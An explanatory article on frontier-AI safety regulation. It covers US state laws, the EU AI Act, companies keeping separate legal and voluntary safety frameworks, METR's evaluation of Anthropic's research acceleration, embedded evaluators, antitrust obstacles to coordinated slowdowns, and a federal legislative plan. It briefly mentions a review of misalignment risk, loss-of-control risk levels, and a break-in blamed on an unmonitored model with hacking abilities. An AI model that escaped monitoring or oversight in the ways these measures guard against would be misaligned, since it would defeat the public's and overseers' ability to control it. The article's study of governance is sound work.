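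A developer that trains a model this large but has less revenue doesn't need a framework. It must still report incidents and, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, provide a high-level transparency report. The law doesn't cover startups that build products on somebody else's model. It also might not cover a developer that uses better methods to match last year's best model with less computing power.

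SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be. Suppose it applied to Larkfield, the invented company whose rule says its misuse filter must stop 95% of dangerous test requests. If managers launched with an 80% filter while that rule stood, the state could fine the company up to $1 million per violation. But waiting for the better filter would cost Larkfield $60 million in sales. A ruling that Larkfield broke the law might cost it more than the fine, because customers would hear about it and injured people could cite it in lawsuits.

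Larkfield could also lower its rule to 75% before the launch. The law would then require it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders could object, but the model would still go on sale on the original date. The law therefore gives managers a reason to rewrite an inconvenient rule instead of breaking it.

Legislators had considered a tougher law. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that one of them would have required annual independent audits from 2030. Another of the California Legislature's analyses lists other provisions they softened. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, though even that would have cost Larkfield less than waiting. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so a company may not have to report some near misses.

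The policy writer Dean Ball thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed standards is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define good ones. Gallagher partly agrees, but argues that companies shouldn't write their own standards either. Gallagher's model is US accounting, where an independent board writes the rules that companies' accounts must follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. Nobody has yet built an equivalent for AI.

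### What New York, Illinois and the European Union add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for covered developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation.

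Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, an idea that California legislators had dropped. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could catch a company that skipped a test, which the public reports required by California might never reveal. But if a company's framework is vague, the audits could achieve as little as certification did in the chemical industry.

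The European Union's AI Act is binding on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Companies can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did when the code came out in July 2025, must show compliance another way.

| | Start date | Who has the main safety duties | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
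| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations with revenue over $500 million | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual audit from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Under the code, independent evaluation of some models |

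The EU's threshold for computing power is a tenth of California's, and the EU sets no minimum revenue, so a small company with a powerful model is less likely to be exempt. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A fine that size could exceed the profit from an early launch, if regulators can show that the company broke a rule.

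### Why companies write a second document for the law

Anthropic supported SB 53. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply. Gallagher calls the new document significantly thinner and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding protections to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the detailed commitments, remained voluntary, and two months later Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

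When Anthropic published the compliance document, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe its own view of best practice, which might go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI has two documents for a similar reason. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", is its official framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU code. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further or use different definitions.

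OpenAI's legal document is broader in some respects than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the framework, and counts an incident with more than 50 deaths as severe, whereas the framework's threshold is thousands. But it is much less definite about what OpenAI must do. Under it, OpenAI won't deploy a model with too much remaining risk until extra measures "sufficiently minimize" that risk, a phrase that critics had already found too loose in the framework. The legal document doesn't repeat the promise to halt development of a model rated Critical. It describes its levels for manipulation, and most of those for loss of control, as exploratory.

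This could make it harder to sue over a departure from the Preparedness Framework, such as the one the Midas Project alleged with GPT-5.3-Codex. If only the *Frontier Governance Framework* counts as OpenAI's legal framework, a company lawyer could argue that the Preparedness Framework isn't enforceable. A state lawyer might reply that the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details on how OpenAI approves releases, or that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. SB 53 bans misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

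The companies have a sensible reason for keeping two documents, since their lawyers would advise them to publish fewer ambitious goals if each one could lead to a fine. But the split also lets a company advertise stronger promises than the state can enforce. A law could prevent this by specifying the minimum a framework must contain, such as how much risk the company will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level.

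### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

The suit could test whether following a safety framework protects a company in court. OpenAI underestimated the model and so left it unmonitored. The company could argue that it followed its testing procedures in good faith and that the tests were wrong. The state could answer that a careful developer monitors an unreleased model with hacking abilities whatever the test results. If the state wins on that argument, developers will have a reason to take precautions that their own frameworks don't require.

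A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents and make its managers testify. That could reveal whether anyone at OpenAI asked for monitoring before the attack and who turned them down. But the process is slow. OpenAI has since released Astra and may release several more models before a court decides anything.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work several times, on varying terms. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought offered little evidence about risk, because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal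 report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but made no redactions.

METR had much better access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It didn't try any unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline its requests for information.

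Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't have surprised them. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many tests of ability. Anthropic's scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

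When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to these tests than its rivals' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October, though it was very unsure of that figure.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from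 figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

A factor of 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, far less than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording mattered because Anthropic's own policy would impose new duties at around a doubling. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low. They disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold and how openly it had described the uncertainty.

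The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redacted evidence was important to its findings, and it shared its main conclusions freely. But it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

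Anthropic's reason is plausible, because the details that would show why research is accelerating could also help a rival accelerate its own. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. One solution would be to show the full evidence to someone who doesn't compete with Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena that evidence.

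Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. METR's work may have made that admission harder to delay, although Anthropic had already warned investors that it was close and based the declaration on its own expectations of future models. There is less reason to think METR's work changed what Anthropic trained, even though the company announced later that month that it would delay its next training run.

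### Can evaluators inside a company check it?

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

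Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving this kind of access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic gave up its veto over their reports. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

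A permanent evaluator inside a company could learn things that a visiting auditor would miss. At Larkfield, a permanent evaluator might hear in January that the misuse filter was failing, then see the managers lower the rule from 95% to 75% a week before launch. An auditor who arrived in April would see only the 75% rule and a model that met it. The permanent evaluator couldn't stop the launch, but could tell the public what the managers had known when they changed the rule.

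Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would treat such relationships as conflicts of interest. In Gyges' view, METR is also too small, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

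Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its findings on the August report. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is some evidence of independence, though one critical report doesn't prove it. The objection about authority is stronger, because if Anthropic ended the arrangement after an embarrassing finding, METR could protest but couldn't demand renewed access. A law that gave evaluators a right of access would solve this problem, and a rule that companies can't choose their own evaluators would reduce the conflicts of interest.

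Other developers have accepted narrower outside reviews. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside those companies. METR got access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies later pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This pledge is also voluntary, and a company could keep it by hiring an undemanding auditor.

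### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

A company that waits for a safety check may lose sales to one that doesn't. Companies could avoid this by all agreeing to wait, but US antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers could argue that an agreement to delay better products does this.

Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. Companies that fix prices also face a prisoner's dilemma, since each could win customers by charging less, but all earn more if none does. Antitrust law bars them from resolving that dilemma by agreement because the public benefits when they compete. In a race to build dangerous AI, the public may benefit if companies do reach an agreement. But a judge can't assume that every agreement described as a safety measure is one, because companies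 trying to protect their profits would describe theirs the same way.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to show that the leaders made an agreement and did not just express the same view. Even if the lawsuit fails, it may make company lawyers more nervous about joint safety talks.

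Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow such talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both positions are reasonable because they suit different kinds of cooperation. Companies can usually share a method for detecting biological weapons requests without affecting prices or launch dates. A joint promise not to train larger models before June would be much harder to defend under antitrust law. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could make it legally safer to share safety methods without permitting companies to agree on limits to training.

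A law that requires every developer to wait would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the leading developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The statement describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". By September, 1,386 employees had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

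The statement calls for the means to slow down, but not for anyone to use them yet. This helps explain why so many senior people supported it, including some who could have slowed their own company's work without waiting for a government. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said developers should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

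### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei set out an early plan for legislation in November 2026. It would:

1. require developers to assess the risks of their models
2. add outside testing and audits
3. place independent evaluators inside the companies
4. set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, perhaps by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one
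5. let the government pace the frontier, with the power to block risky training.

The fourth and fifth parts go well beyond the state laws, which let a developer train any model as long as it publishes the required documents and follows them. If Congress passed these parts, a company and its American rivals would all have to wait, even if their own frameworks didn't call for it. Amodei also wants the United States to seek agreement with China while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. Without such an agreement, American companies could still worry that Chinese developers would catch up while they waited.

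David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, often by keeping out new competitors. Anthropic could afford audits and permanent evaluators more easily than a startup could. It would also gain if customers came to see government approval as a mark of quality.

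But parts of Amodei's plan would hurt Anthropic. A compulsory wait before using a new model for research would slow the leading companies most, since they have the strongest models, and it could give their competitors time to catch up. Amodei also opposes protecting companies that comply with the rules from lawsuits, a protection that a business trying to capture its regulator would want. The charge of regulatory capture would be more convincing if the final rules imposed the same fixed costs on small developers with less capable models. A revenue threshold like California's would spare small developers much of that expense.

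Safety campaigners, by contrast, have complained that Anthropic's proposals were too weak. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

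Amodei's November plan is stricter. He argues that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees. By contrast, the recommendations the Trump administration had made to Congress in March would, according to Gallagher, override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks at the federal level. If Congress followed them, developers might no longer be legally required to keep the promises in their frameworks, and the Illinois audits might never begin.
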